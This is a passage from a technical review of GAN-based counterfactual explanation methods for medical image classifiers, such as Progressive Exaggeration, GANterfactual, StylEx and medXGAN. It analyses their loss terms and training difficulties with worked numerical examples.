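$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the Wasserstein loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ the classification loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the L1 penalty, which counts double for X-rays without the finding, so their maps should be nearly blank. This is why Attri-Net, unlike VA-GAN, does not need the label in advance. The last term pulls each map towards a learned average map for its class. The L1 weight is again 100 against an adversarial weight of 1, but here the classification loss also pushes the maps of positive X-rays away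 from zero.

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) changed *Attri-Net* to multiply the map by the regression weights and show the user only the positive values. In the two-pixel example, the map is $(-1,-1)$ because both pixels carry signs of the class. If the regression uses only the first entry, its weights are $(-w, 0)$, and the weighted map is $(w, 0)$. The weighted map therefore shows which part of the evidence in the plain map the regression used. To understand the whole model, a developer can inspect the weights together with the average maps of each class.

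Sun and colleagues regard such a model as faithful by definition, because the explanation is the decision mechanism. This is true of the step from the map to the answer, except that the display leaves out evidence against the finding. The regression also uses only block averages, so when an edge moves within a block, the darkening on one side and the brightening on the other may cancel out and have no influence on the answer, even though the change stands out in the map.

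A deep network computes the map from the image, and nothing explains how it does so. In the two-pixel example the pixels always agree, so the generator could compute both entries of the map from the first pixel, as $M(x) = (-x_1, -x_1)$, without changing any training loss. If the regression then used only the second entry, the weighted map would mark the second pixel even though the answer depended entirely on the first.

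The 2024 version also adds a guidance loss with weight 30, which penalises the share of the map that lies outside a region marked by experts. Few images have such marks. In the ChestX-ray8 dataset, 880 of 108,948 X-rays do, so for the rest Sun and colleagues used the union of all the boxes marked for the same finding. For two findings without any boxes, they used a square of 300 by 300 pixels, which covers 88% of the image and so constrains the map very little. The loss affects only where the generator changes the image, and the generator can still base those changes on pixels outside the region. This weakens Sun and colleagues' argument that constraining the map constrains the decision because the map is part of it.

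Guidance also changes the purpose of the map. In 2023 Sun and colleagues noticed strong attributions outside the marked boxes, and suggested that these could be further effects that correlate with the disease but that clinical graders do not record. Baumgartner left out the classifier in order to find such effects. The guidance loss suppresses them along with any shortcuts.

ICAM and Attri-Net explain only the classifiers trained as part of them. A hospital that wanted to understand its existing classifier would have to replace it with one of these models.

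## Theory of the conditional approach: an image for a chosen classifier output

A conditional GAN can explain an existing classifier. Researchers keep the classifier's weights fixed while they train the generator. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019), the user chooses the output that the classifier should give for the generated image. Suppose the classifier $f$ gives an X-ray a score of 0.83 for pleural effusion. The user can request a version that scores 0.25, or a series from 0 to 1 in which the signs of fluid gradually appear. Singla and colleagues' 2022 method, which removed the meniscus from an X-ray, is a medical extension of this one.

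### From a requested score to an image

Three networks train together. An encoder $E$ condenses the original image into a code. A generator $G$ draws a new image from that code and a condition, and a discriminator $D$ scores how real an image looks and how well it fits its condition. If $c$ is the requested score and $b(c)$ is the condition computed from it, the altered image is

$$x_c = G(E(x),\, b(c)) .$$

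The discriminator needs a discrete condition because it has separate weights for each one. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, ten in the 2022 version, and use the bin number as the condition. The X-ray with a score of 0.83 is in the ninth bin, and a request for 0.25 is in the third. The generator receives the bin through conditional batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts its internal features by amounts that depend on the bin. It never receives the exact number, so requests for 0.21 and 0.29 produce the same image.

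Singla and colleagues used the largest number of bins that fitted in their graphics card's memory and trained stably. Conditional batch normalisation works best when every training batch contains the same number of images from each bin, and a batch of 32 images holds about three from each of ten bins. Larger images would mean smaller batches and fewer bins, so the changes between successive images in the series would be more abrupt.

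The bins are based on the outputs of $f$ for real images, so the method does not need a doctor's diagnosis. An X-ray that $f$ misclassifies goes into the bin for the score $f$ gave it. This matters for auditing because the classifier's mistakes are often the cases that most need explaining.

### How the discriminator uses the bins

Write $p$ for the distribution of real images with their bins and $q$ for that of generated images with the requested bins. Under the original GAN loss, the best discriminator bases its decision on the ratio of the two, whose logarithm splits into two parts:

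$$\log\frac{p(x,k)}{q(x,k)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + \log\frac{p(k\,|\,x)}{q(k\,|\,x)} .$$

The first part is about realism alone, and the second is about whether the image fits bin $k$. A projection discriminator, an existing design for conditional GANs, copies this structure:

$$D(x,k) = \psi(\phi(x)) + v_k^{T}\phi(x) .$$

Here $\phi$ is a network that extracts features from the image, $\psi$ turns them into a realism score, and $v_k$ is a list of weights for bin $k$. In this form the ten bins are unrelated categories, and nothing in the design reflects that the third is closer to the fourth than to the ninth. Singla and colleagues changed the second term so that it respects the order:

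$$D(x,k) = \psi(\phi(x)) + \sum_{i<k} v_i^{T}\phi(x) .$$

The sum for the third bin contains $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the sum for the ninth contains $v_1$ through $v_8$. Neighbouring bins now differ by a single list of weights, which can be used to test whether an image's score lies above the boundary between them.

The discriminator learns from real images what X-rays with a score between 0.2 and 0.3 look like, and compares the generated X-ray with them. It does not run $f$ on the generated images.

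The 2019 paper trains the networks with a hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\,1-D(x,b(f(x))))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\big[\max(0,\,1+D(x_c,b(c)))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\big[D(x_c,b(c))\big] .$$

The generator's loss looks like that of a Wasserstein GAN, but the discriminator's loss is different. Scoring a real image above 1 or a generated one below −1 does not reduce the hinge loss any further, whereas a Wasserstein critic's loss has no such limit. In the earlier example, where all real data are at 0 and all generated data are at $t$, any discriminator that outputs at least 1 at 0 and at most −1 at $t$ has a hinge loss of zero, however large or small $t$ is.

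The 2022 paper gives the adversarial loss in the original logarithmic form, which is not a Wasserstein loss either. Its discriminator uses spectral normalisation, which caps how far each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. This limits the slope of $D$, as a gradient penalty would, but $D$ still does not estimate the Wasserstein distance.

### Matching the classifier's score

A realistic image that resembles others in the third bin may still get the wrong score from $f$. Another loss term therefore measures the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between $f$'s score for the generated image and the requested score. Removing this term from the 2022 system reduced the share of images that changed the classifier's output by the required margin from over 90% to under 50%.

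Suppose the X-ray that scored 0.83 comes back with a score of 0.40 after a request for 0.25. The classifier's output amounts to two probabilities, 0.40 for effusion and 0.60 for no effusion, and the request to 0.25 and 0.75. The divergence of the generated score from the requested one is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(0.40\,\|\,0.25) = 0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.25} + 0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.75} \approx 0.188 - 0.134 = 0.054 \text{ nats},$$

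where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Hardly any of this comes from the bins. If requests are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3 and the image always scores 0.25, the average divergence is about 0.002 nats.

The two papers write the term in opposite directions. The calculation above follows the 2022 paper, which measures the generated score against the request. The 2019 paper measures the request against the generated score, which gives

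$$D_{\text{KL}}(0.25\,\|\,0.40) = 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.40} + 0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.60} \approx 0.050 \text{ nats}.$$

Here the choice hardly matters, but it does when the classifier is very sure of the wrong answer. Let $q$ be the generated score, $p$ the request and $s = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ the log-odds of $q$, the number that the classifier computes just before converting it into a probability. The slopes of the two terms are

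$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = q-p, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s}D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = q(1-q)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

At a score of 0.40, the slopes are 0.15 for the 2019 direction and 0.17 for the 2022 direction. If the generated image still scores 0.999, they are 0.75 and 0.008. The 2022 term then gives the generator almost no gradient for changing an image that $f$ classifies with high confidence, so the discriminator has to provide it.

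The 2022 direction also fails for a request of exactly 0 or 1, because the divergence is infinite unless the generated score matches it perfectly. Singla and colleagues request 0 and 1 when they evaluate their counterfactuals. Training on the midpoints of the outer bins, 0.05 and 0.95, or clipping the values would avoid the problem. The formula alone does not show which direction the released code computes or how the code treats the endpoints.

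### Getting the original back

Two more terms keep the altered image connected to the patient. In the 2019 version they are

$$\|x - G(E(x),\, b(f(x)))\|_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|x - G(E(x_c),\, b(f(x)))\|_1 .$$

The first is for self-reconstruction. When the requested bin is the one the X-ray is already in, here the ninth, the generator should return the X-ray unchanged. The second is for cycle consistency. The generator receives the X-ray it altered for the third bin, with a request for the ninth, and the term compares its output with the original.

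The complete objective is

$$\min_{E,G}\max_D\; \lambda_{\text{cGAN}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cGAN}} + \lambda_f\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_{\text{rec}}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}) ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ contains the KL term and the discriminator's score for the bin. Singla and colleagues tested different weights on a classifier that tells young faces from old ones, starting from 1, 1 and 100. With those weights, a face-recognition program matched 72% of the altered faces to the originals. With no reconstruction terms it matched none. Removing the KL term raised the share to 99%, which suggests that meeting the classifier's score costs some likeness. The size of that cost is uncertain, because the share was 97% when they multiplied the KL weight by ten and 42% when they multiplied it by a hundred. Such an irregular pattern may reflect the luck of individual training runs.

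No term compares $x$ with $x_c$ directly, so, as in CycleGAN, these terms do not penalize changes to the anatomy that the generator can later undo.

Medical images raised a further problem. A GAN with an encoder tends to drop small or unusual details, and a pacemaker or a wire takes up few pixels. Singla and colleagues replaced the plain L1 distance in both terms with a context-aware reconstruction loss. For an original $x$ and a reconstruction $x'$ it is

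$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x,x') = \sum_j \frac{\sum_u S_j(x)_u\,|x_u - x'_u|}{\sum_u S_j(x)_u} + D_{\text{KL}}(O(x)\,\|\,O(x')) .$$

$S$ is a segmentation network that divides the X-ray into lungs, heart and background, so $S_j(x)_u$ is 1 if pixel $u$ belongs to region $j$ and 0 otherwise. The first term averages the error within each region and then adds the averages, so an error confined to a region that covers 1% of the image counts a hundred times as much as it would in an average over all pixels. $O$ is an object detector that draws boxes around devices in the original. The second term compares its confidence that these boxes contain a device in the original with its confidence for the same boxes in the reconstruction. The detector learned each kind of object from 300 hand-labeled X-rays.

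This loss also applies only to the reconstructions, so a pacemaker can disappear from the counterfactual and reappear in the reconstruction without penalty. The detector found a pacemaker in 52% of the counterfactuals whose originals had one, compared with 40% under the plain L1 loss. The detector was about 80% accurate, so it may have missed some pacemakers that were present.

Singla and colleagues approximate a saliency map by taking the absolute difference between the images generated for requested classifier outputs of 0 and 1. Because both images come from the generator, details that the encoder loses in the same way from both do not appear in the difference. Comparing a generated image with the original would show those losses as if they were part of the explanation. The drawback is that neither image in the comparison is the patient's actual X-ray.

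Both versions need the output of $f$ and its gradient with respect to the input. The 2022 version also assumes access to the classifier's training data or an equivalent dataset. Although the papers call the classifier a black box, a hospital that can only send images to a vendor's server and receive scores could not train the generator this way, because it would need the network itself or a service that also returned gradients.

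### Changes that do not affect the score

If the generated image gets the requested score, the generator has changed something that affects the output of $f$. The discriminator may cause other changes, because it compares the image with real images from the requested bin.

Suppose a classifier detects fluid perfectly and ignores chest drains, and that 80% of X-rays with fluid show a drain, while 10% of those without fluid do. If half the X-rays given to the generator have fluid, 45% have a drain. When the generator is asked for a low score, the discriminator compares its outputs with real low-scoring X-rays, of which only 10% have a drain. To match them, the generator has to remove at least 35 of every 45 drains. The reconstruction terms penalize removing a drain only to the extent that the generator can't redraw it later from a trace hidden in the altered image.

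In the extreme case, fluid and drains always occur together, and the explanation does not depend on which one the classifier uses. If $f$ uses only fluid and $f'$ uses only drains, both classifiers give the same score to every real X-ray, so their bins are identical. If the generator produces only realistic X-rays, the KL terms and every other term in the objective are also identical. A generator that perfectly explains $f$ by these criteria therefore also perfectly explains $f'$. The objectives can differ only on images with only one of the two signs, which the discriminator penalises as unrealistic.

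Real datasets usually contain some X-rays with fluid and no drain. These images would distinguish the two classifiers, but if they are rare, they have little influence on the average loss. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* starts from the classifier and reports changing the classification with far smaller alterations than state-of-the-art generative models make. This fits the idea that generative models alter more than is needed to change the classification. Smaller alterations are not necessarily better, though, since adversarial noise can also change a classification with very small alterations. The paper leaves to future work whether clinicians find these images useful for auditing.

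### A squared error added to CycleGAN

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2020) based *GANterfactual* on CycleGAN, with one generator that turns normal X-rays into pneumonia X-rays and another that does the reverse. They argued that an ordinary CycleGAN does not explain a classifier, because the classifier may ignore redundant features and makes mistakes. It may therefore not change its output when an image is converted to the other class.

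Their remedy was a term that runs the classifier on each translated image. Let $A$ be the normal class, $B$ the pneumonia class and $f$ the probability of pneumonia. The classifier outputs one probability for each class, and both are wrong by the same amount, so the squared error has a factor of 2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[2\,(1-f(G_{AB}(a)))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[2\,f(G_{BA}(b))^2\big] .$$

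The full objective adds this term, with weight 1, to the two adversarial losses, the cycle-consistency loss with weight 10, and an identity loss like DeScarGAN's with weight 1.

The target is always complete certainty. If an X-ray with a score of 0.83 becomes one with a score of 0.40, the term is $2 \times 0.40^2 = 0.32$, and it would still push the score down at 0.25. Mertes and colleagues chose this target because they wanted striking images that lay people could understand. They noted that a target such as 0.49 against 0.51 would give counterfactuals near the decision boundary. Like the 2022 KL term, the squared error has almost no gradient with respect to the log-odds when the classifier is certain of the non-target class.

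The term addresses the second reason better than the first. It pushes the generator to include a feature that $f$ uses, but the adversarial losses still push it to change every other feature that separates the two collections. In the two-pixel example, where $f$ reads only the first pixel, CycleGAN already darkens both. The term is then close to zero, so the second pixel stays dark.

It also does not fully handle the classifier's mistakes, because the two collections are sorted by the dataset's labels. Suppose $f$ classifies a healthy X-ray as pneumonia. An explanation would have to turn it into an image that $f$ classifies as normal, which is the task of $G_{BA}$. But the identity loss trains $G_{BA}$ to leave healthy X-rays unchanged, and the classifier term applies to $G_{BA}$ only for X-rays with pneumonia. The other generator, $G_{AB}$, would change the image toward pneumonia, which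 $f$ already predicts. $G_{BA}$ may still change the prediction if the X-ray resembles those with pneumonia, but no loss term trains it to do so. The classifier had an accuracy of 91.7% on 2,972 test images, so it misclassified roughly 250. Sorting the training images by the classifier's predictions instead of their labels would remove the conflict.

Training the generators by gradient descent means differentiating the new term through $f$, so in practice the method requires the same gradient access as Progressive Exaggeration. Mertes and colleagues, however, state that it requires only a binary classifier that returns class probabilities. Once trained, the generators run without a classifier.

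### One generator for many classes

CycleGAN needs a separate generator for each direction between each pair of classes, which makes 90 generators for ten handwritten digits. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) trains a single generator that receives the image and the label of the target class. Its discriminator outputs a realism score and a class prediction. The discriminator learns to predict the class from real images, and the generator's loss falls when the discriminator assigns the altered image to the target class.

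Zhao (2020), in *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, attached a fixed classifier to a generator of this kind. The generator outputs a map to add to the image, as in VA-GAN. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and a target class $t$, its loss is the sum of five terms, all with weight 1:

- an adversarial loss on $x + G(x,t)$;
- a classification loss from the discriminator, $-\log D_{\text{cls}}(t\,|\,x+G(x,t))$;
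- a cycle-consistency loss;
- an explanation loss from the fixed classifier, $-\log f_t(x+G(x,t))$, where $f_t$ is its probability for class $t$;
- an L1 penalty on the map from $y$ to $t$ and on the map back.

Zhao writes the adversarial term as the standard logarithmic loss but says that the architecture and training details fully follow StarGAN. In the StarGAN paper, Choi and colleagues also present the logarithmic loss first, but their implementation replaces it with a Wasserstein loss and a gradient penalty of weight 10. Zhao therefore probably trained a conditional Wasserstein GAN. Only the code could confirm this, because Zhao departs from StarGAN by giving the cycle term a weight of 1 instead of 10.

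The realism score in this design does not depend on the target class. An unaltered image of a 6 is perfectly realistic whatever the target, so only the two classification losses, and not the adversarial loss, push it towards a 5. This makes adversarial examples a more serious risk than in Progressive Exaggeration, where the discriminator compares the altered image with real images from the requested bin. Faint noise that fooled both classifiers would satisfy the classification losses and add little to the cycle and L1 terms, so training would discourage it only if it lowered the realism score.

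Zhao raised this concern and reported that no adversarial examples appeared. Zhao's explanation was that the generator must produce natural-looking images and the discriminator makes it hard to fool the classifier. That is plausible for the handwritten digits, letters and Chinese characters in the experiments, where faint grey noise on a plain background is easy to detect. It is less certain for photographs or X-rays, which have their own texture. The method performed worse on photographs of similar bird species, which Zhao attributed to the general difficulty of translating between many classes.

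A trained generator needs one forward pass for each explanation. On one graphics card it produced about 201 images a second, compared with 63 for a method that optimises each image separately and 6 for one that searches for regions to swap between images. These speeds exclude the time needed to train the generator, and each new classifier requires training again.

The table applies each classifier term to the same case, an X-ray that scores 0.83 before it is altered and 0.40 after. Two of the methods don't take a numerical request, so their target is "no effusion".

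| Method | Classifier term | Value at a score of 0.40 | Score at which it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, 2019 | KL, request against generated score | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Singla and colleagues, 2022 | KL, generated score against request | 0.054 | 0.25 |
| Mertes and colleagues | Squared error | 0.32 | 0 |
| Zhao | Negative log probability of the target class | 0.51 | 0 |

The values show how much the terms differ on the same image. They don't measure each term's influence on training, which also depends on its weight and on the other losses. All four need gradients from $f$ during training.

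### Searching the generator for separate features

A counterfactual that changes the heart, the lungs and a drain at once does not show which change affected the classifier's score. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, introduced StylEx to change one feature at a time. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a generator that produces an image through a sequence of layers. At each layer, a list of numbers called the style vector controls how strongly each internal feature contributes. The numbers from all layers are the coordinates of the generator's StyleSpace. Earlier work had found that many of these coordinates each control one recognisable property, such as the shape of the eyes.

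An ordinary StyleGAN2 has no contact with the classifier and may fail to draw what the classifier relies on. StylEx therefore adds an encoder $E$ and joins its code to the classifier's output $f(x)$. Simple linear layers (with an added constant) turn the combined code into style vectors, from which the generator produces a reconstruction $x' = G(E(x), f(x))$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + D_{\text{KL}}(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)) .$$

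$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the logistic GAN loss, so StylEx is not a Wasserstein method. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is a smoothness term from StyleGAN2. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ compares the reconstruction with the original by their pixels, by a perceptual distance based on a separate network's features, and by their encoder codes.

The KL term resembles the one in Progressive Exaggeration, but it compares the classifier's output on the reconstruction with its output on the original and doesn't involve a requested change. If the original scored 0.83 and its reconstruction 0.40, the term would be 0.46 nats, indicating that the generator had lost information $f$ uses.

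The benefit of including the classifier in the generator's training depended on the images. For a classifier of a retinal disease, a generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes, and none of its edits changed the predicted class. When the classifier was included, changing up to ten coordinates was enough to change the predicted class for every image tested. For classifiers of age and gender in faces, including the classifier made a difference of less than one percentage point, probably because a generator trained without it already produces features as large as glasses and beards.

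AttFind, a search run only after training, produces the counterfactuals. It takes a set of images that $f$ does not assign to class $y$ and proceeds as follows.

1. For each image, change one style coordinate up and then down, generate both images and record how far the classifier's score for $y$ moves. The score here is the logit, the value before conversion to a probability.
2. Repeat this for every coordinate and average the effects over the images. Set aside any coordinate that raises the score in both directions, because its effect is inconsistent.
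3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Remove the images for which this one change had a large enough effect, and repeat the selection on the rest until no images remain or the list is long enough.

For a particular image, the user can view the most influential coordinates one by one. If none of them changes the predicted class alone, a greedy search adds the most influential remaining coordinate at each step until the class changes. Unlike training, both searches need only the outputs of $f$.

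Because AttFind measures the effect of each coordinate on $f$, it gives more direct evidence than a map of everything that changed. In the two-pixel example, if each pixel had its own coordinate, AttFind would select the first pixel's coordinate and ignore the second's. But the training loss does not require this separation. When the pixels always agree in the data, a generator can reproduce every image with one coordinate that controls both, and AttFind would then select that coordinate. The measured effect comes from everything the coordinate changes, including changes that nobody notices. If the coordinate that adds glasses to a face also deepens the wrinkles slightly, the experiment cannot show which of the two raised the classifier's age estimate.

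The edited images are also less certain to be realistic, because the discriminator compares real images with reconstructions during training and is never applied to the edits, which are made later. This can help explain $f$, since an edit may separate features that always occur together in the data. But the resulting image may also be unlike anything $f$ has received, in which case the output of $f$ may reveal little about its ordinary decisions.

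*Explaining in Style* warns that the edits show what changes the classifier's output but may not change the true class. For example, adding a moustache can lower the score for "female" even when the person is female.

### A faster search, and a pacemaker

AttFind is slow because it tests every channel in StyleSpace, which has 3,040 channels for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Testing each channel in two directions on 600 images requires about 3.6 million generated images per round. *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted StylEx to chest X-rays and replaced this search with EigenFind. EigenFind uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation in StyleSpace and tests only the top eight, which reduces a round to 9,600 images. The search took 5 minutes instead of 12 hours and found counterfactuals for almost as many X-rays as AttFind.

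The generator and discriminator both receive the class label that $f$ predicts, so training requires the classifier's predictions, and the search also requires its scores. The drawback of the faster search is that each direction combines many coordinates and so may change several features together. The eight directions are also the ones along which the generator's images vary most, and these may not be the ones that matter most to $f$. A subtle feature that $f$ relies on heavily could be missing from all eight.

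In one of their counterfactuals for an enlarged heart, a pacemaker appeared. Atad and colleagues took this as evidence that the classifier had learned to associate heart disease with pacemakers. The generator clearly had learned this association. Patients with enlarged hearts are more likely to have a pacemaker, and, as with the chest drains, the generator may add one whether or not it affects the output of $f$. The change in score doesn't show whether $f$ responds to the pacemaker, because the same direction in StyleSpace can also widen the heart.

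Singla and colleagues tested whether their own classifier relied on pacemakers. They took X-rays of 300 patients with pacemakers whom it had classified as having an enlarged heart, masked the pacemaker and filled the gap from the surrounding area. The classifier's score changed by 0.03 on average, so it evidently did not depend much on pacemakers, even though they often disappeared from its counterfactuals. This result does not carry over to Atad's classifier, which was trained on a different dataset, but the same test would have shown whether the pacemaker mattered to that classifier.

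### Separate codes for anatomy and disease

Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, in *medXGAN*, tried to build the separation into the generator's input. Their generator receives two random codes. The code $z_1$ is for the patient's anatomy and $z_2$ for the signs of disease as the classifier recognises them. For a negative image $z_2$ is zero, and for a positive one it is a random draw, since a disease can take many forms in the same body. The objective is the original GAN loss plus the cross-entropy from the fixed classifier,

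$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log f_y(G(z_1,z_2)) ,$$

where $y$ is the intended class and $f_y$ the classifier's probability for it.

The method has no encoder, so to explain a real image, the user runs gradient descent on the two codes until the generated image matches the real one in its pixels and in the classifier's output. Setting $z_2$ to zero then gives the negative version, and moving $z_2$ gradually shows the changes between the two. The method needs gradients from $f$ for training and for every new explanation. It explains the generator's approximation of the image, so a detail that the approximation misses cannot appear in the explanation.

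Dravid and colleagues justify the separation with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. With the signs written out, their bound is

$$I(y;\,G(z_1,z_2)) \;\ge\; H(y) + \mathbb{E}\,\log f_y(G(z_1,z_2)) ,$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before anyone has seen the image. For two equally common classes it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If $f$ gives every generated image a probability of 0.99 for its intended class, the bound is about 0.68 nats, so the image reveals nearly everything about the class.

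This proves that the class can be read from the image, but not that $z_2$ controls only the disease or that $z_1$ fixes the anatomy. A generator that redrew the ribs whenever $z_2$ changed could reach the same bound. So could one that wrote the class into the image as invisible noise, if $f$ responded to it. No term in the objective compares the negative and positive images that share a $z_1$. In the examples that Dravid and colleagues show, the lungs and skeleton stay in place. The loss would be just as low if they moved, so the cause must lie in the network and its training.

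## Training records and replications: how these networks fail to train

An ordinary classifier's loss falls as the network improves, so developers can use it to track training. A GAN's loss is harder to interpret because each network's score depends on how good the other one is. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained a Wasserstein GAN on photographs of faces, and its loss did not fall even though the generated faces got better.

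The classifier's predictions do not reveal a failed GAN either. Singla and colleagues trained a version of their X-ray system without the adversarial loss, so the discriminator contributed nothing. For the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, the share of generated images that changed the classifier's prediction by the required margin fell only from 91% to 89%. But the images got much worse. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, rose from 166 to 200 for normal X-rays and from 137 to 189 for abnormal ones. The share of pacemakers preserved in the altered images fell from 52% to 20%.

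### A discriminator that is too accurate

The original GAN loss gives the generator a useful gradient only while the discriminator is uncertain. Suppose the discriminator computes a score $s$ for a generated image and converts it into the probability $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the image is real. The two versions of the generator's loss then have these slopes:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\log(1-D) = -D, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s}(-\log D) = -(1-D).$$

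If the discriminator gives the image a probability of 0.001, the first loss passes on a thousandth of the gradient of $s$ with respect to the pixels, and the second passes on nearly all of it. But neither loss controls the size of that gradient, which can be almost zero or extremely large. As Stanczuk and colleagues recount, Arjovsky and Bottou proved in 2017 that under the original loss the generator's gradient shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches its optimum.

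Developers therefore had to keep the discriminator good enough to be informative but not too good. The Wasserstein critic removes this conflict because its slope stays near 1 even when it separates real from generated images perfectly, so more training should only make its gradients more accurate.

Baumgartner and colleagues used this freedom in VA-GAN. They usually made five critic updates for each update of the map generator, but made 100 for each of the first 25 generator updates and for every hundredth one. Over the first 1,000 generator updates, this adds up to 8,325 critic updates, 30% of them during the first 25. They did this to keep the critic close to its optimum throughout training. The critic's weights are random at the start, so without the extra early updates its gradients would send the generator in arbitrary directions.

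Singla and colleagues also update their discriminator five times per generator update, although their loss carries a risk of overtraining it. Their spectral normalisation reduces that risk.

GANs can produce good results with fewer than five discriminator updates per generator update. In *The relativistic discriminator*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) trained discriminators to judge whether a real image looks more realistic than a generated one. One variant with a gradient penalty needed only one discriminator update per generator update and produced better images than a Wasserstein GAN with the same kind of penalty.

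### Small batches and normalisation

Brain scans are so large that a graphics card with 12 GB of memory could hold only two real and two generated volumes at a time. Gradients from so few scans are noisy, so Baumgartner and colleagues summed them over six batches before each update. If the batches are independent, this cuts the random error relative to the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt6$, or about 2.4. Training took about 24 hours on one card.

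Each critic update thus used 12 baseline scans, so the 2,500 critic updates that accompanied the first 25 generator updates used 30,000. If the scans were spread evenly over the participants, the training set held roughly 3,700 scans across both classes. The critic therefore processed each baseline scan more than eight times on average over those updates. A critic can memorise its real images under such conditions, and the gradient penalty of 10 may be one of the few things that prevented it.

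Small batches also interfere with batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature by its average and spread over the current batch. Baumgartner and colleagues found it important not to use it in the critic. Early in training, the generated scans look very different from the real ones, so an average over both does not represent either group well, and they suspected that this stopped the critic from learning. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) describes a second problem, which arises with similar gradient penalties. The penalty treats each image separately, but batch normalisation makes an image's score depend on the other images in its batch. Baumgartner and colleagues also tried layer normalisation, which uses only the features of a single scan, and saw no improvement. They kept batch normalisation in every layer of the map generator except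 the last.

Summing gradients over six batches does nothing for normalisation, because each average still comes from one small batch. The same obstacle limits Singla's conditional GAN. Its generator uses conditional batch normalisation, which turns a feature value $u$ into

$$\gamma_k\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_k .$$

The average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ come from the whole batch, while $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned for the requested bin $k$ of classifier scores.

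Suppose a feature is 0 in images with a low requested score and 1 in images with a high one. In a batch with equal numbers of both, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, so a low-score image enters the next step as −1. If three quarters of the batch are high-score images, $\mu$ is 0.75 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, and the same image enters as −1.73. The generator therefore draws an image differently depending on what else is in the batch. Also, when a batch has no images from a bin, that bin's $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ get no gradient. If batches of 32 images were drawn at random from ten equally common bins, 31% of them would be missing at least one bin.

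Singla and colleagues therefore balanced the bins, collecting 2,500 to 3,000 X-rays for each. Their images were 256 by 256 pixels, a lower resolution than standard chest X-rays, and they acknowledge that this limits the evaluation of fine details. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of pixels, doubling the width and height would cut the batch from 32 images to eight, leaving room for only two bins at about three images per bin.

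### Images that the generator leaves out

Mode collapse is milder when the generator starts from a patient's image. The generator is more likely to omit some kinds of image than to turn every patient into the same healthy brain. VA-GAN's L1 penalty discourages the large changes this would require, and CycleGAN could not recover the original images from that one brain. *Explaining in Style* gives such omissions as one reason for StylEx's classifier term, which should stop the generator from collapsing into a single label. Its example is a GAN trained on retinal images, which may not generate the signs of a particular disease.

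The omission can produce a false explanation. Some people without Alzheimer's disease have naturally large ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. If the generator never produces images of such brains, a patient whose ventricles were always large will get a baseline image with smaller ones. The difference map then marks the patient's normal anatomy as an effect of the disease.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the ordinary discriminator, which scores real and generated images separately and so needs only a single boundary between the two groups. The generator can then lower its loss by moving all its images just across that boundary, and spreading them over every kind of real image doesn't lower the loss further. Earlier mathematical work that they cite found exponentially many bad solutions of this type, in which gradient descent can get stuck.

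Their remedy builds on Jolicoeur-Martineau's relativistic discriminator. It scores a generated image $y$ against a real image $x$, and the discriminator minimises, while the generator maximises,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\log\big(1+e^{D(y)-D(x)}\big),$$

where $D$ is now an unbounded score. A generated image has to do well against each real image with which it is paired, which in effect puts a boundary near every real image. The work they cite shows that this loss has no bad local solutions caused by missing kinds of image.

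The test dataset for the losses was Stacked MNIST, which combines handwritten digits into 1,000 equally common combinations. A separate classifier counts how many combinations appear among the generated images, and the KL divergence measures how evenly the generator covers them. If the divergence is in nats, a value of $d$ is what images spread evenly over $1000\,e^{-d}$ combinations would give. The last column lists this number of combinations.

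| System | Combinations found | KL divergence | Equivalent number of equally common combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN loss, small network | 693 | 0.927 | 396 |
| Relativistic loss, small network | 1,000 | 0.078 | 925 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 959 | 0.73 | 482 |
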